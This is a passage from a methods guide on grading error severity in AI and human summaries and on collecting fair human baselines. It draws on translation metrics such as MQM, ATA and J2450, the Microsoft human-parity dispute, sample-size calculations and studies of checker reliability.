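The weight given to an error can depend on who will use the score. In the 1999 draft of J2450, 5 points meant a very serious error and 1 point meant an error with minimal consequences for the repair. But Schütz (1999), adapting the metric in *Deploying the SAE J2450 Translation Quality Metric in MT Projects*, gave 5 points to every spelling mistake made by a machine translation system. A mechanic can usually understand a misspelled word, but for the system's developers it indicated a fault in the dictionary or the software that they needed to fix.

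**The American Translators Association (ATA)** grades translators who want its certificate. Each candidate translates two passages of about 250 words. Graders give each error 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points, with more points for errors that disrupt the text more. On the form in ATA's *Framework for Standardized Error Marking* (2023), only errors that affect the transfer of meaning, such as additions, omissions and misunderstandings of the source, can get 8 or 16 points, while errors in grammar, spelling, punctuation and writing quality get at most 4. The grader can subtract up to three points for exceptionally good translations of particular phrases.

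A passage with 18 or more error points fails. ATA's *Grading Procedure* requires a pass on both passages from both graders, and a third grader steps in if the two disagree. Graders hardly ever use the top of the scale. ATA's *Death by a Thousand Cuts* quotes Mikkelson, a speaker on the grading system, who had never seen a 16-point error and called even 8-point errors rare. Small errors can add more points than one might expect. The ATA Chronicle (2022) gives the example of a candidate who translates the same term as "Treasury Ministry" in one paragraph and "Finance Ministry" in the next. Graders might give this 4 points, since readers could think there are two ministries.

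ISO 5060:2024 is an international standard for evaluating translations, and its main error categories match those of MQM. According to Slator's *New ISO Standard 5060 Focuses on Human Evaluation to Ensure Translation Quality*, checkers label every error critical, major or minor. The standard offers guidance instead of fixed requirements. Balbo explains in *ISO 5060:2024* that translation companies and their clients decide what counts as critical, and that a single wrong number could qualify in a medical text. According to ISO's *Translation services* (2024), the guidance covers human translations, machine translations that people have corrected, and raw machine output. An evaluator comparing people with AI also needs one set of rules for both.

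Two European schemes show how differently organizations that do similar work can score errors. In *Framework for Translation Quality Metrics*, Prieto Ramos (2023) grades legal translations for international institutions and gives errors 1, 2, 3 or 5 points. A critical error can also disqualify the translation. His example is a Spanish translation that turned $870,941 of interest to be reimbursed into $870.94 million.

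The European Parliament's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) assigns 50 points to a minor error, 150 to a major one and 1,500 to a critical one. It multiplies the total by 100, divides by the number of characters in the sample and subtracts the result from 100. In a sample of 1,500 characters, roughly a page, a minor error lowers the score by about 3, a major one by 10 and a critical one by 100.

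The table shows how many minor errors it takes to equal one error of the most serious kind.

| Scheme | Points, from least to most serious | Minor errors that equal one of the most serious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| J2450, wrong terms only | 2, 5 | 2.5 |
| Prieto Ramos | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 5 |
| ATA | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 16 |
| MQM, official defaults | 1, 5, 25 | 25 |
| European Parliament | 50, 150, 1,500 | 30 |

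The top level does not mean the same thing in every scheme, which explains some of the spread. Even so, the schemes clearly differ in how many small errors equal one large one.

### One translation marked under two schemes

Suppose a French leaflet about a medicine contains these sentences:

> Prenez deux comprimés une fois par semaine avec un verre d'eau. Évitez l'alcool pendant le traitement. Appelez votre médecin si vous avez de la fièvre.

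A translator writes:

> Take two tablets once a day with a glass of water. Avoid alcohol during the treatement. Call your doctor if you have the fever.

"Une fois par semaine" means "once a week", so a patient who followed the translation would take seven times the right dose. The other two errors are trivial. The table gives plausible marks under MQM's default weights and the ATA's rules, assuming these sentences come from a 250-word passage with no other errors.

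| Error | MQM | ATA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "once a day" for "once a week" | 25 | 8 or 16 |
| "treatement" | 1 | 1 |
| "the fever" for "a fever" | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 10 or 18 |

The translation fails badly under MQM. Its 27 points in 250 words equal 108 points per 1,000 words, and Lommel and colleagues set the limit at 10 in one example. They add that in many systems a single critical error means a fail, whatever the total.

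Under the ATA's rules, whether the passage passes depends on how many points the grader gives the wrong dose. At 8 points, the passage passes comfortably. At 16, a penalty Mikkelson had never seen, it fails by one point, so one well-translated phrase elsewhere would be enough for it to pass.

The schemes differ because they serve different purposes. The ATA tests whether a candidate is competent, and a competent translator can make one careless slip. A hospital has to decide whether it can hand out the leaflet. An evaluator deciding whether a tool's summaries are safe to use is in the hospital's position, so a scheme in which one error can fail the text is the better model.

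### Adjusting for length

A total of 27 points means little without the length of the text. MQM therefore converts totals to a standard length, usually 1,000 words:

points per 1,000 words = total points × 1,000 ÷ number of words checked

The simplest score subtracts the points per 100 words from 100, but nearly all acceptable texts then score between 97 and 100. Many organizations prefer a calibrated score, which stretches this range. They choose a limit, meaning the most points they would accept per 1,000 words, and a pass mark that corresponds to it:

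score = 100 − points per 1,000 words × (100 − pass mark) ÷ limit

In an example from Lommel and colleagues, the limit is 20 points and the pass mark is 85. A text with 15.6 points per 1,000 words scores 100 − 15.6 × 15 ÷ 20 = 88.3, so it passes.

Calibration makes scores easier to read but does not change which texts pass. It can also hide large differences. Lommel and colleagues imagine a buyer of legal translations who accepts up to 5 penalty points per 1,000 words and a buyer of technical help pages who accepts up to 28. If both set the pass mark at 85, a legal text and a help page could both score 85 even though the help page had more than five times as many penalty points per word. To interpret an AI system's score of 88, a reader therefore also needs to know the penalty limit.

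Both scores are linear, so a text twice as long is allowed twice as many errors. Some evaluators find that this does not match their judgment. A large buyer of translations told Lommel and colleagues that one major mistranslation was enough to fail a one-page sample. A seven-page sample should then fail at seven such errors under the linear rule, but the buyer would want to fail it at three or four.

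Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, propose a limit that rises more and more slowly with length:

*E*(*x*) = *a* ln(1 + *bx*)

*E* is the number of points allowed in a text of *x* words, and *a* and *b* are constants that the organization calculates from two limits it has set. In their example, a client accepts 5 points in 1,000 words and 2 points in 250 words, which gives *a* = 3.688 and *b* = 0.00288. The curve is more lenient than the linear rule for short texts and much stricter for long ones.

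| Words checked | Points allowed, linear | Points allowed, non-linear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 7.0 |
| 5,000 | 25 | 10.1 |

The evidence for the curve is thin. Gladkoff and colleagues asked quality managers at three large companies how many minor errors they would accept in texts of various lengths, and told them to go by feeling and not to calculate. The number the managers would accept rose more slowly as the texts got longer. But they were imagining errors rather than reading texts that contained them, and the instruction not to calculate may have discouraged answers proportional to length.

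The statistical comparison uses seven answers from one company. They rise in exact proportion to length from 2 errors in two pages to 5 in five pages, then more slowly to 8 in 20 pages. Gladkoff and colleagues report that their curve explains 94% of the variation in these answers and a straight line only 4%. The line fits badly partly because they forced it to start at zero. Without that restriction, a straight line explains about 78%. It would be an odd rule, since it would allow almost three errors in a text with no words, but the gap between the two models is much smaller than the published one.

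Most evaluators of summaries can probably ignore the curve, which describes how one reader loses patience over a long document. A set of 100 summaries of 150 words each contains 15,000 words, but no reader will read them all in one sitting, so an evaluator has no reason to be stricter with the whole set than with each summary. The curve may be useful for a single long summary, such as a 20-page digest of a public inquiry.

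Lommel and colleagues consider scores for samples under about 250 words too uncertain to use, and they cite an earlier recommendation of more than 200 sentences for a stable score. Many summaries are shorter than 250 words, so an evaluator should calculate one score for a large set of summaries rather than rely on individual scores.

The number of errors per word also depends on whether the evaluator counts the words of the source or those of the output. This matters little in translation, where evaluators usually count source words and the two texts are about the same length, but a summary is shorter than its source. If an evaluator divides by the length of the summary, a writer can improve the score by adding harmless sentences. When people and an AI system summarize the same sources, dividing by the length of the sources avoids this problem because the divisor is the same for both.

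### Where the weights come from

Most of the weights come from professional judgment. Lommel and colleagues argue that points should rise exponentially from one level to the next because the risk does, but they give no data showing that a major error is five times as bad as a minor one.

*Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) tested several sets of error weights on translations of social media posts and similar texts. One set, which it describes as MQM's suggestion, gives 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major error and 10 for a critical error. The researchers drew two random subsets of 5,000 items to check how stable the rankings were under each set of weights, and found that the suggested weights gave the most stable rankings.

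Stable rankings are useful, but they do not show that the weights are right. An evaluator who counted only spelling mistakes might get very stable rankings that have nothing to do with whether readers are misled.

There is better evidence that a weighted total mostly reflects accuracy. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) split WMT's penalty points into accuracy points and fluency points, then compared translation systems two at a time. Accuracy points alone gave the same winner as the total in 96% of pairs on average, compared with 76% for fluency points alone. This may be because checkers consider accuracy errors more serious, or because the systems in these campaigns differed more in accuracy than in fluency.

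Ranking systems by accuracy and by fluency still gave different results in 26–33% of pairs. An evaluator measuring faithfulness should therefore add up only accuracy errors, so that good style cannot make up for a changed meaning.

Nobody has shown that one set of weights is correct, and the choice of weights can reverse the result of a comparison. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of errors at each severity level along with any total, so that readers can apply their own weights.

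### Grading possible harm

Translation schemes mostly grade what an error does to the text. In medicine, researchers can often also grade what it might do to a patient. Some use a scale from 0 to 7, adapted from a harm scale of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, with higher numbers for worse potential harm. A checker would probably give a 0 to a wrong ward number in a hospital discharge summary. Leaving out a severe penicillin allergy would score near the top, even if the summary had no other faults.

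Harm is more concrete than "usability", and the scale treats omissions the same way as additions and distortions. But the checker has to guess the consequences. The next doctor might see the allergy in another record, or the patient might mention it. Two careful checkers can agree that the allergy is missing but disagree about what would happen as a result.

A risk matrix splits each such guess into two. The checker rates how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is, for example from 1 to 5 each, and multiplies the two ratings. If the missing allergy could be fatal (5) but another record would usually reveal it (2), the risk score is 10.

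Multiplying severity by likelihood gives the same score to an error that could kill someone but is very unlikely to (5 × 1) and one that is almost certain to cause a trivial inconvenience (1 × 5), though few hospitals would consider these equally important. Evaluators can also count frequency twice by mistake. If they rate each error individually and add up the scores, the total already reflects frequency because common errors appear in it more often, so "likelihood" should mean only the chance that an error, once made, leads to harm. If "likelihood" means how often the AI makes this kind of error, it belongs in the rating of the error type as a whole.

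Harm scales work best where the likely harms are physical. A news summary that attributes a racist remark to the wrong politician would probably score 0 on a scale of harm to patients, but most editors would call it one of the worst errors in a summary.

### What AI summary benchmarks grade

FRANK (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), a benchmark for software that detects errors in summaries, sorts errors by type. Some types cover errors within a single statement, such as a wrong person or date. Others cover errors in the links between statements, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person. Two more types cover information that is not in the source and sentences too ungrammatical to understand.

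These types help a developer find out what a system gets wrong, but they are a poor guide to how serious an error is. For example, the news item about the Mill Lane library reports that the council will close it on Saturdays from March. A summary that gives the month as April and one that gives the day as Monday both get the time wrong. The first might cause someone one or two wasted trips in March, while the second would mislead Saturday visitors for as long as the closure lasts.

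FaithBench (Bao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of summaries by more recent language models, comes closer to grading severity. It separates unwanted additions and distortions from benign ones, and labels cases in between "questionable". A benign addition is not in the source, but it follows from common knowledge or reasoning and a reader would accept it. For example, a summary might describe Lyon as a French city when the article never mentions France.

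But FaithBench does not grade the unwanted errors any further, so a slightly wrong date and a reversed conclusion get the same label. Neither benchmark marks omissions, so a summary that left out every warning in its source could be marked error-free on both.

### A four-level scale for summaries

Asgari and colleagues classify an error as major if it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. This test can also work outside medicine if the evaluator considers whether the error could change what the reader would conclude or do. The four-level scale proposed here is based on the structure of MQM, but nobody has tested it yet.

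Suppose this invented text is the source, and the reader wants to know whether the inhaler would suit someone in the family:

> In a six-month trial with 412 adults, the Airwell inhaler reduced asthma attacks by about a fifth. The trial did not include children. People with an irregular heartbeat should not use the inhaler. It goes on sale in May and will cost £31.

| Level | Effect on the reader | Addition or distortion | Omission or lost qualification |
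| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligible | Understands everything relevant just as well | "some 410 adults" | "by a fifth", without "about" |
| Minor | Gets a detail wrong or misses it, but reaches the same conclusion and acts the same way | "an eight-month trial" | No mention of how long the trial lasted |
| Major | Reaches a different conclusion on a point that matters, or acts differently without serious harm | "halved asthma attacks" | No mention that the trial left out children, so a parent assumes that it covered them |
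| Critical | Could act in a way that causes serious or lasting harm | "safe for people with an irregular heartbeat" | No warning about an irregular heartbeat |

"Harm" includes financial, legal and reputational harm as well as injury. If a summary falsely accuses someone of fraud, the error is critical even though the reader who believes it may not be harmed.

**The evaluator has to choose the reader first.** The sentence about children matters to a parent but not to a pharmacist who only wants to know when to order stock. If a summary is for the general public, the evaluator can grade each error for the most vulnerable readers likely to see it. The evaluator must use the same reader for human and AI summaries, and should write down the choice before anyone starts marking.

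An omission at the lowest level is not an error, because the reader did not need the missing content. The scale therefore helps in deciding what to count as an error, as well as how to grade it.

**Qualifications need a separate check.** Words such as "about", "in adults" or "if the council agrees" are easy to lose, and the sentence usually still looks accurate without them. A checker can read the summary's sentence with and without the missing words and compare what a reader would conclude from each version. Dropping "about" makes no difference in this comparison. But a summary of a proposal that drops "if the council agrees" would lead readers to think the decision had already been made, which is normally a major error.

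**Errors that readers would notice can be graded one level lower.** If the summary gave the price of the inhaler as £31 million, hardly anyone would believe it. Prieto Ramos similarly counts an error as minor if it is obvious and does not affect content or comprehension. The $870 million in his example of a critical error was more dangerous because a reader might well have believed it.

**A repeated error counts once**, at the most serious level it reaches. Otherwise, a single misunderstanding repeated throughout a long summary could outweigh several separate errors in a short one. Prieto Ramos applies nearly the same rule to repeated mistakes in a translation.

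This scale is harder to apply than the split between major and minor errors in studies of medical quotations, because the checker has to imagine a reader. But an organization can base its policies on it. A newsroom could, for example, decide to accept minor errors at the rate its own staff make them, correct every major error, and stop using a tool after a critical one.

An evaluator who needs a single total could use MQM's points, which are 0, 1, 5 and 25 for its four levels. Those points come from translation and are no better supported for summaries. Reporting critical errors separately would be safer, because they can be hard to see in an average that includes many harmless summaries.

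### Measuring the effect on readers

All these schemes rely on a checker to predict how an error will affect someone else. Researchers can also test the effect directly. In September 2026, Sim, Eiger and Kohno reported an experiment with 328 people who had watched a video. After an accurate summary, 83.6% of people recalled a key detail of the video, compared with 44.8% after a misleading one.

The difference of almost 39 percentage points is large, especially since these people had seen the source. Most people who use an AI summary have not read the source, so they can't check the summary against their memory of it, and the effect on them could be even larger.

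Recalling one detail doesn't show what someone will conclude or decide, though. They might forget the detail and still act sensibly, or remember it and draw the wrong conclusion from the rest. The result also applies only to the misleading summary people saw, so it cannot be used as a general weight for misleading summaries.

An evaluator could use a similar design to test the four-level scale. Checkers would grade a set of errors. Researchers would then insert each error into an otherwise accurate summary, assign readers at random to the accurate or the faulty version, and ask what they concluded and what they would do. If major errors changed the decisions of 20 in every 100 readers and minor errors changed those of 1 in 100, a weight of 20 to 1 would fit the evidence better than MQM's 5 to 1. If the two kinds of error had the same effect, the checkers' grades would not be measuring how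 serious an error is.

Such tests would be too expensive to run for every error in an evaluation, and detecting rare effects would require many readers. Researchers also could not let people act on a dangerous mistake about a medicine, so for critical errors they would have to ask readers what they intended to do. But testing a few dozen typical errors would be feasible, and evaluators could then weight similar errors by how the tested ones affected readers.

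## Collecting human summaries that can fairly be compared

The cheapest human baseline is a set of texts that people have already written. Many summarization datasets include such reference texts, and researchers score AI summaries automatically by comparing them with these references. But the people who wrote the references usually had a different task from the AI.

### Why existing reference texts make poor baselines

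XSum, a well-known dataset, pairs 226,711 BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. Each "summary" is the article's opening sentence, and the rest of the article is the source.

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three trained annotators compare 500 of these sentences with the rest of their articles. All three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported in 76.9% of the sentences. Additions appeared in 73.1% of sentences and distortions in 7.4%. The four AI systems they tested had unsupported content in 73.1% to 79.3% of their summaries, so by this count these systems were about as faithful as the BBC journalists.

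The journalists weren't summarizing, though. They knew the story and had no reason to repeat in the article what the opening sentence had already said. One opening sentence, for example, dates a London mayoral election to 2016, and the rest of the article never mentions the year. Maynez and colleagues checked the systems' additions and found that over 90% were false, but they presumed without checking that the journalists' additions were true. The distortion rates, 7.4% for the journalists and 17–20% for the systems, give a fairer comparison.

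Scientists who write abstracts of their own papers know more about the work than the papers contain. Published reference summaries may also be in an AI system's training data, and the system could then partly reproduce them. An evaluator who wants a fair baseline therefore usually has to collect new summaries.

### The claim of human parity in translation

Translation researchers learned in 2018 how much the design of a comparison can matter. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that Microsoft's system translated as well as professionals. It defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, saw single sentences and scored how accurately each translation conveyed the source on a scale from 0 to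 100.

| Translation | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 |
| Human, from scratch | 68.5 |
| Human, correcting Google Translate's output | 67.3 |
| Sogou, the best system in WMT's 2017 campaign | 62.3 |
| Human reference supplied with the WMT test | 62.1 |

Microsoft's system tied with the first human translation and significantly beat the other two. If Hassan and colleagues had used only the reference supplied with the test, they could have reported that machines were far better than people. Because they knew this reference contained errors, they ordered a new translation and told the translators not to use online translation tools.

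They also published their data, so others could test the claim. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) pointed out that only half of the 2,001 Chinese test sentences came from Chinese news. The rest came from English articles that WMT's translators had put into Chinese, and Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, which probably makes it easier for a machine to translate.

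Toral and colleagues had five people rank the translations, showing them each sentence together with the ones before and after it. The human translation ranked significantly higher on sentences originally written in Chinese. On the other sentences, the machine ranked slightly higher, but not significantly. Microsoft's own scores showed much the same pattern. The two professional translators among the raters saw a gap between human and machine almost three times as large as the three bilingual researchers did, and the researchers' gap was not significant.

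Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, used only articles originally written in Chinese and hired professional translators as raters. When the raters compared single sentences for accuracy, they preferred the machine in 50% of cases and the human in 41%, which was not a significant difference. When they compared whole articles, they preferred the machine in 37% and the human in 52%, which was a significant difference. In one article, the human translator called an app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine gave it three different names, an inconsistency that a rater who sees one sentence at a time cannot notice.

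So professional raters and original sources were not enough to change the verdict on accuracy in that experiment. Whole documents seem to have made the difference. Both re-tests were small, with five raters in one and four per type of judgment in the other.

The two teams then published a joint analysis, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). For this analysis, they also ordered a second human translation from another agency, which edited it heavily to make the English fluent. One of the researchers marked errors in 150 sentences from each translation without knowing which was which.

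| Translation | Sentences with an error | Total errors | Sentences with missing words that changed the meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's human translation | 81 | 129 | 22 |
| Second human translation | 103 | 177 | 62 |
| Microsoft's system | 118 | 237 | 34 |

The totals count each type of error at most once per sentence. The editing had apparently removed content as well as awkward phrases. Professionals who compared the accuracy of the second human translation and the machine's found no significant difference, even on whole articles. An evaluator who had happened to hire that agency would again have found parity in accuracy.

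Läubli and colleagues made five recommendations:

- Choose professional translators as raters.
- Show them whole documents.
- Have them judge fluency as well as accuracy.
- Do not edit the human translations heavily for fluency.
- Use texts originally written in the source language.

In 2019 WMT began using only texts originally written in the source language and showing raters the surrounding text. Under the new rules, the human translation from English into Czech significantly beat a system that had outscored human translators the year before.

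The systems in this dispute are long out of date, but the design lessons also apply to summaries. The main exception is fluency, which an evaluator interested only in faithfulness can ignore.

### Choosing the writers

If a city council wants to know whether an AI tool could take over from the clerks who summarize planning reports for its website, those clerks should write the baseline summaries. Crowd workers who have never read a planning report would probably make more errors than the clerks, which would make the AI look better, while senior planners would probably make fewer and make it look worse. If the tool would only assist the clerks, the council should compare clerks who have the tool with clerks who don't.

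Relying on volunteers can also bias the comparison in favor of humans, because the most confident clerks may volunteer first. The council should invite every clerk, or a random sample, and record how many decline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends recording participants' experience, previous use of AI and performance on a short test before the study begins. The council could then check whether the clerks who took part were typical.

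A baseline from one or two people doesn't show how well clerks work in general. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared people with embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. Much of its design is worth copying for a matched baseline. People and software got the same items and the same scoring, and the researchers first tried out the instructions on a small subset. But only two people did each English task, and only one did each task in other languages. All were men aged 20 to 35 who worked in language technology, so their scores may be a poor guide to how other people would do.

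### Sources, instructions and length

The clerks and the AI should summarize the same reports, chosen at random from those the council actually receives. If the AI gets routine reports and the clerks get the complicated ones, the AI will look better than it is. Deliberately picking reports that confuse AI will make the clerks look better than they are. Both also need the same material, including any maps and tables.

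Instructions for people and for an AI can look alike and still favor the AI, because developers often refine the AI's instructions over many trials, while people get a paragraph that nobody has tested. The council should test both sets of instructions on reports that it will not use in the comparison.

The rule on outside knowledge should be the same for the human writers and the AI. A clerk who has followed a development for years may mention an earlier application that the report leaves out. If only the AI has been told to use nothing but the report, the comparison will favor it, because checkers will count the clerk's background knowledge as an unsupported addition, as happened with the journalists in XSum.

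The instructions should also name the reader, the purpose and the length, for example "150 to 180 words for residents deciding whether to object". Without a length limit, the side that writes more has more chances to add or distort something, and the side that writes less will probably omit more. Without a stated reader and purpose, a clerk might write for councilors and the AI for residents, and whichever guessed wrong would seem to omit more. If a summary is too long, the clerk or AI that wrote it should shorten it, because an evaluator who cuts it could introduce or remove errors.

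### Time, tools and pay

If the comparison is with ordinary practice, clerks should have about as much time as they normally spend, since a tight limit would favor the AI and an unusually long one would favor the clerks. The council can observe a few clerks at work to set the limit, and should record how long each summary takes. Clerks should also be able to look back at the report and use their usual dictionary and spellchecker, because taking these away would favor the AI.

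The AI's working conditions need the same attention. If the evaluator generates five AI summaries and keeps the best but accepts each clerk's only attempt, the comparison favors the AI. The AI should get as many attempts as the council would give it in practice, and the evaluator should record the model version and settings.

Paying people per summary rewards speed, so they may skim, which favors the AI. Hourly pay at the normal professional rate, perhaps with a modest bonus for accuracy, avoids this. A large bonus could make clerks more careful than they usually are, which would favor people and bring the baseline closer to the standard of careful expert work.

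Some summaries will be unusable, for example because a clerk summarized the wrong report. The evaluator should write the exclusion rules before seeing any results, and someone who doesn't know who wrote each summary should apply them. If the evaluator removes careless human summaries after seeing the results but keeps the AI's worst ones, the comparison will favor people.

### Undisclosed AI use

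People who agree to write a summary may have an AI system write it. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, used AI when asked to summarize research abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, used AI for a similar task.

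More recent estimates of how often online workers use AI vary widely. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their records on the platform. They found AI help in only 1% of 712,930 submissions. But these submissions covered all kinds of studies, and they note that AI use can be much more common in tasks such as summarizing. They also could not see the workers' use of other AI services. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found that the share of AI-assisted survey responses ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk.

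When human writers use AI without disclosing it, the gap between the measured human and AI error rates shrinks, so whichever side is worse looks closer to the better one than it is. Suppose people write seriously faulty summaries 15% of the time and the AI does so 10% of the time. If the AI secretly wrote 30% of the "human" summaries, the human rate would appear to be 13.5%, and the study would need about twice as many summaries to detect the difference.

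Asking people not to use AI helps, but not enough. In a second experiment with 720 workers, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that AI use fell from 28% to 16% when they forbade it and showed the text as an image, which workers could not copy. Using an image would probably work less well now, because today's AI systems can read images. Of 31 workers whose summaries showed strong signs of AI use, only 11 admitted it. Payment rules do little to discourage AI use either. Among submissions whose payment had been decided, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 that were AI-assisted even though the studies explicitly banned AI. The researchers running those studies approved and paid for all 60.

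Blocking copy and paste also removes useful evidence of AI use, namely the pasted text. Xu and Malkin recommend recording and analyzing keystrokes. More simply, the council could have its clerks write in supervised sessions on computers without AI tools.

If the clerks already use AI in their daily work, though, banning it would test them under conditions they no longer work in. A ban could also favor the AI in the comparison if the clerks have become used to its help. For such clerks, the council could collect two clearly labeled baselines, one with the clerks working unaided and one with them using their normal tools.

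### Removing signs of authorship

Checkers who know which summaries come from the AI may look harder for errors in them, which favors the human writers. If they trust the AI, they may check its summaries less carefully. Before checking begins, someone else should replace the writers' names with codes, put all the summaries into the same plain format and shuffle them.

Nobody should rewrite sentences to make them sound more alike, because that could change their meaning. Some clues to authorship will remain, such as typos or phrases that AI systems often use. After marking each summary, checkers can guess whether a human or an AI wrote it. If they are right much more than half the time, the evaluator should report that the checking was only partly blind.

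### How many summaries to collect

A small study can easily miss a real difference. Suppose 10% of the AI's summaries and 15% of the clerks' contain at least one major or critical error. The usual formula for the number of summaries needed from each side is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the two rates were equal, the study would wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. The 0.842 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists, at 80%. With rates of 10% and 15%, the formula gives 686 summaries per side.

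| Rates to tell apart | Summaries needed per side |
| --- | --- |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 10% and 15% | 686 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,319 |

A study with only 50 summaries per side would miss the difference between 10% and 15% almost nine times in ten. The definition Hassan and colleagues used would count each miss as human parity. Their own study was much larger, with at least 1,827 scores per translation, but the definition makes parity easiest to find in the studies least able to detect a difference.

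Pairing by source, where a clerk and the AI summarize the same reports, can reduce the number of summaries needed. The evaluator can look at the reports where exactly one of them made a serious error, because reports where both failed or both succeeded don't show which is better. The size of the reduction depends on how often both make serious errors on the same reports.

| Reports where both summaries are seriously faulty | Reports needed |
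| --- | --- |
| 1.5% (no more than by chance) | 689 |
| 5% | 469 |
| 8% | 281 |

In the middle row, the council would need 469 summaries from each side, about a third fewer than without pairing. Even in the first row, where pairing saves no summaries, checkers would have only 689 reports to read instead of up to 1,372. Pairing also prevents either side from getting easier reports by luck.

These calculations treat the summaries as independent, but summaries by the same clerk tend to resemble each other. For estimating the human error rate, the effective number of summaries is the actual number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number per clerk and *ρ* is the correlation between summaries by the same clerk. If 24 clerks write 20 summaries each and *ρ* is 0.05, their 480 summaries give about as much information as 246 by different people. It is therefore better to have many clerks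 write a few summaries each than to have a few clerks write many.

Critical errors need even larger samples because they are rare. If checkers find none in 100 AI summaries, a true rate near 3% is still just plausible, because the chance of finding none at that rate is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 10,000 summaries a year, a 3% rate would mean 300 with a critical error. As a rule of thumb, when a sample of *n* summaries contains no critical errors, the upper limit for the true rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 summaries with no critical errors.

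Few organizations can collect samples this large. If a clerk needs 40 minutes per summary, writing 469 summaries takes more than 300 hours, not counting the time to check them. A smaller study can still help identify common types of error, but the evaluator should report the smallest difference it could have detected.

### What to disclose

Readers can judge whether a baseline was fair only if the evaluator describes how it was collected. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether AI systems have dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. Its list of what to report about human baselines needs little change for summaries. The examples in the table are invented.

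| What STREAM asks for | Level | Example for the council's study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people and their qualifications | Minimum | 24 clerks with 1 to 19 years in the job |
| How they were recruited | Full credit | All 31 clerks invited; seven declined |
| Human results | Minimum | 15% of 480 summaries had a major or critical error |
| Uncertainty, and differences between the human and AI tests | Full credit | 95% confidence interval 10.5% to 19.5%, allowing for 20 summaries per clerk; clerks read the reports as PDFs, the AI as plain text |
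| Time allowed and resources | Minimum | 60 minutes; full report, dictionary and spellchecker; no AI tools |
| How people were motivated, and time actually spent | Full credit | Normal hourly pay and a small accuracy bonus; 41 minutes on average |

STREAM requires these details in the report itself, even if another organization collected the baseline. Evaluators without a human baseline must explain why they lack one and offer another comparison. When the baseline consists of summaries, evaluators should also disclose the length limit, the rule on outside knowledge, and how they prevented undisclosed AI use and hid who wrote each summary.

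A poor human baseline makes an AI look more capable. In a test of dangerous knowledge, this makes the AI look more dangerous and leads to extra caution, but in a test of summaries it makes the AI look safer to use than it is.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) shows why disclosure matters. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores of human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three. But they note beside their chart that the experts took a harder version of one test, about problems in virology experiments, because they had to find every correct answer while the model only had to pick one.

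## Checking the people and models who mark the errors

Checkers miss some errors and mark some correct sentences as wrong, so every error rate depends partly on who did the checking. The choice of checker can also determine whether people or AI score better, because checkers may find one side's errors more easily than the other's.

### Errors that several people overlook

For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) collected 96 AI summaries of short stories that amateur writers had posted on Reddit. Three freelancers judged every sentence, and a summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them marked the same sentence. The freelancers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.85, and by their labels 63.5% of the summaries were faithful.

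Subbiah and colleagues checked the same summaries in two more ways. Three of the researchers labeled each summary and discussed their disagreements until they reached a verdict. Separately, GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary, and three new freelancers considered the list before giving their own labels. After the researchers merged the results and removed false alarms from the GPT-4 method, only 37.5% of the summaries still counted as faithful. The table gives counts calculated from the researchers' percentages.

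| Checkers | Unfaithful summaries found, out of 60 | Faithful summaries wrongly marked, out of 36 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 0 |
| Researchers, after discussion | 43 | 0 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 15 |

The two zeros come from the method, since the merged list accepted every error that the first two groups had found.

Many of the missed errors were small but clear once someone had pointed them out. In one summary, a gay man turns a woman down and calls her a Karen, but in the story his husband calls her that. In another, a terrier is named Tomorrow, when the dog only believes that is his name, because someone he loves keeps telling him "I'll see you tomorrow."

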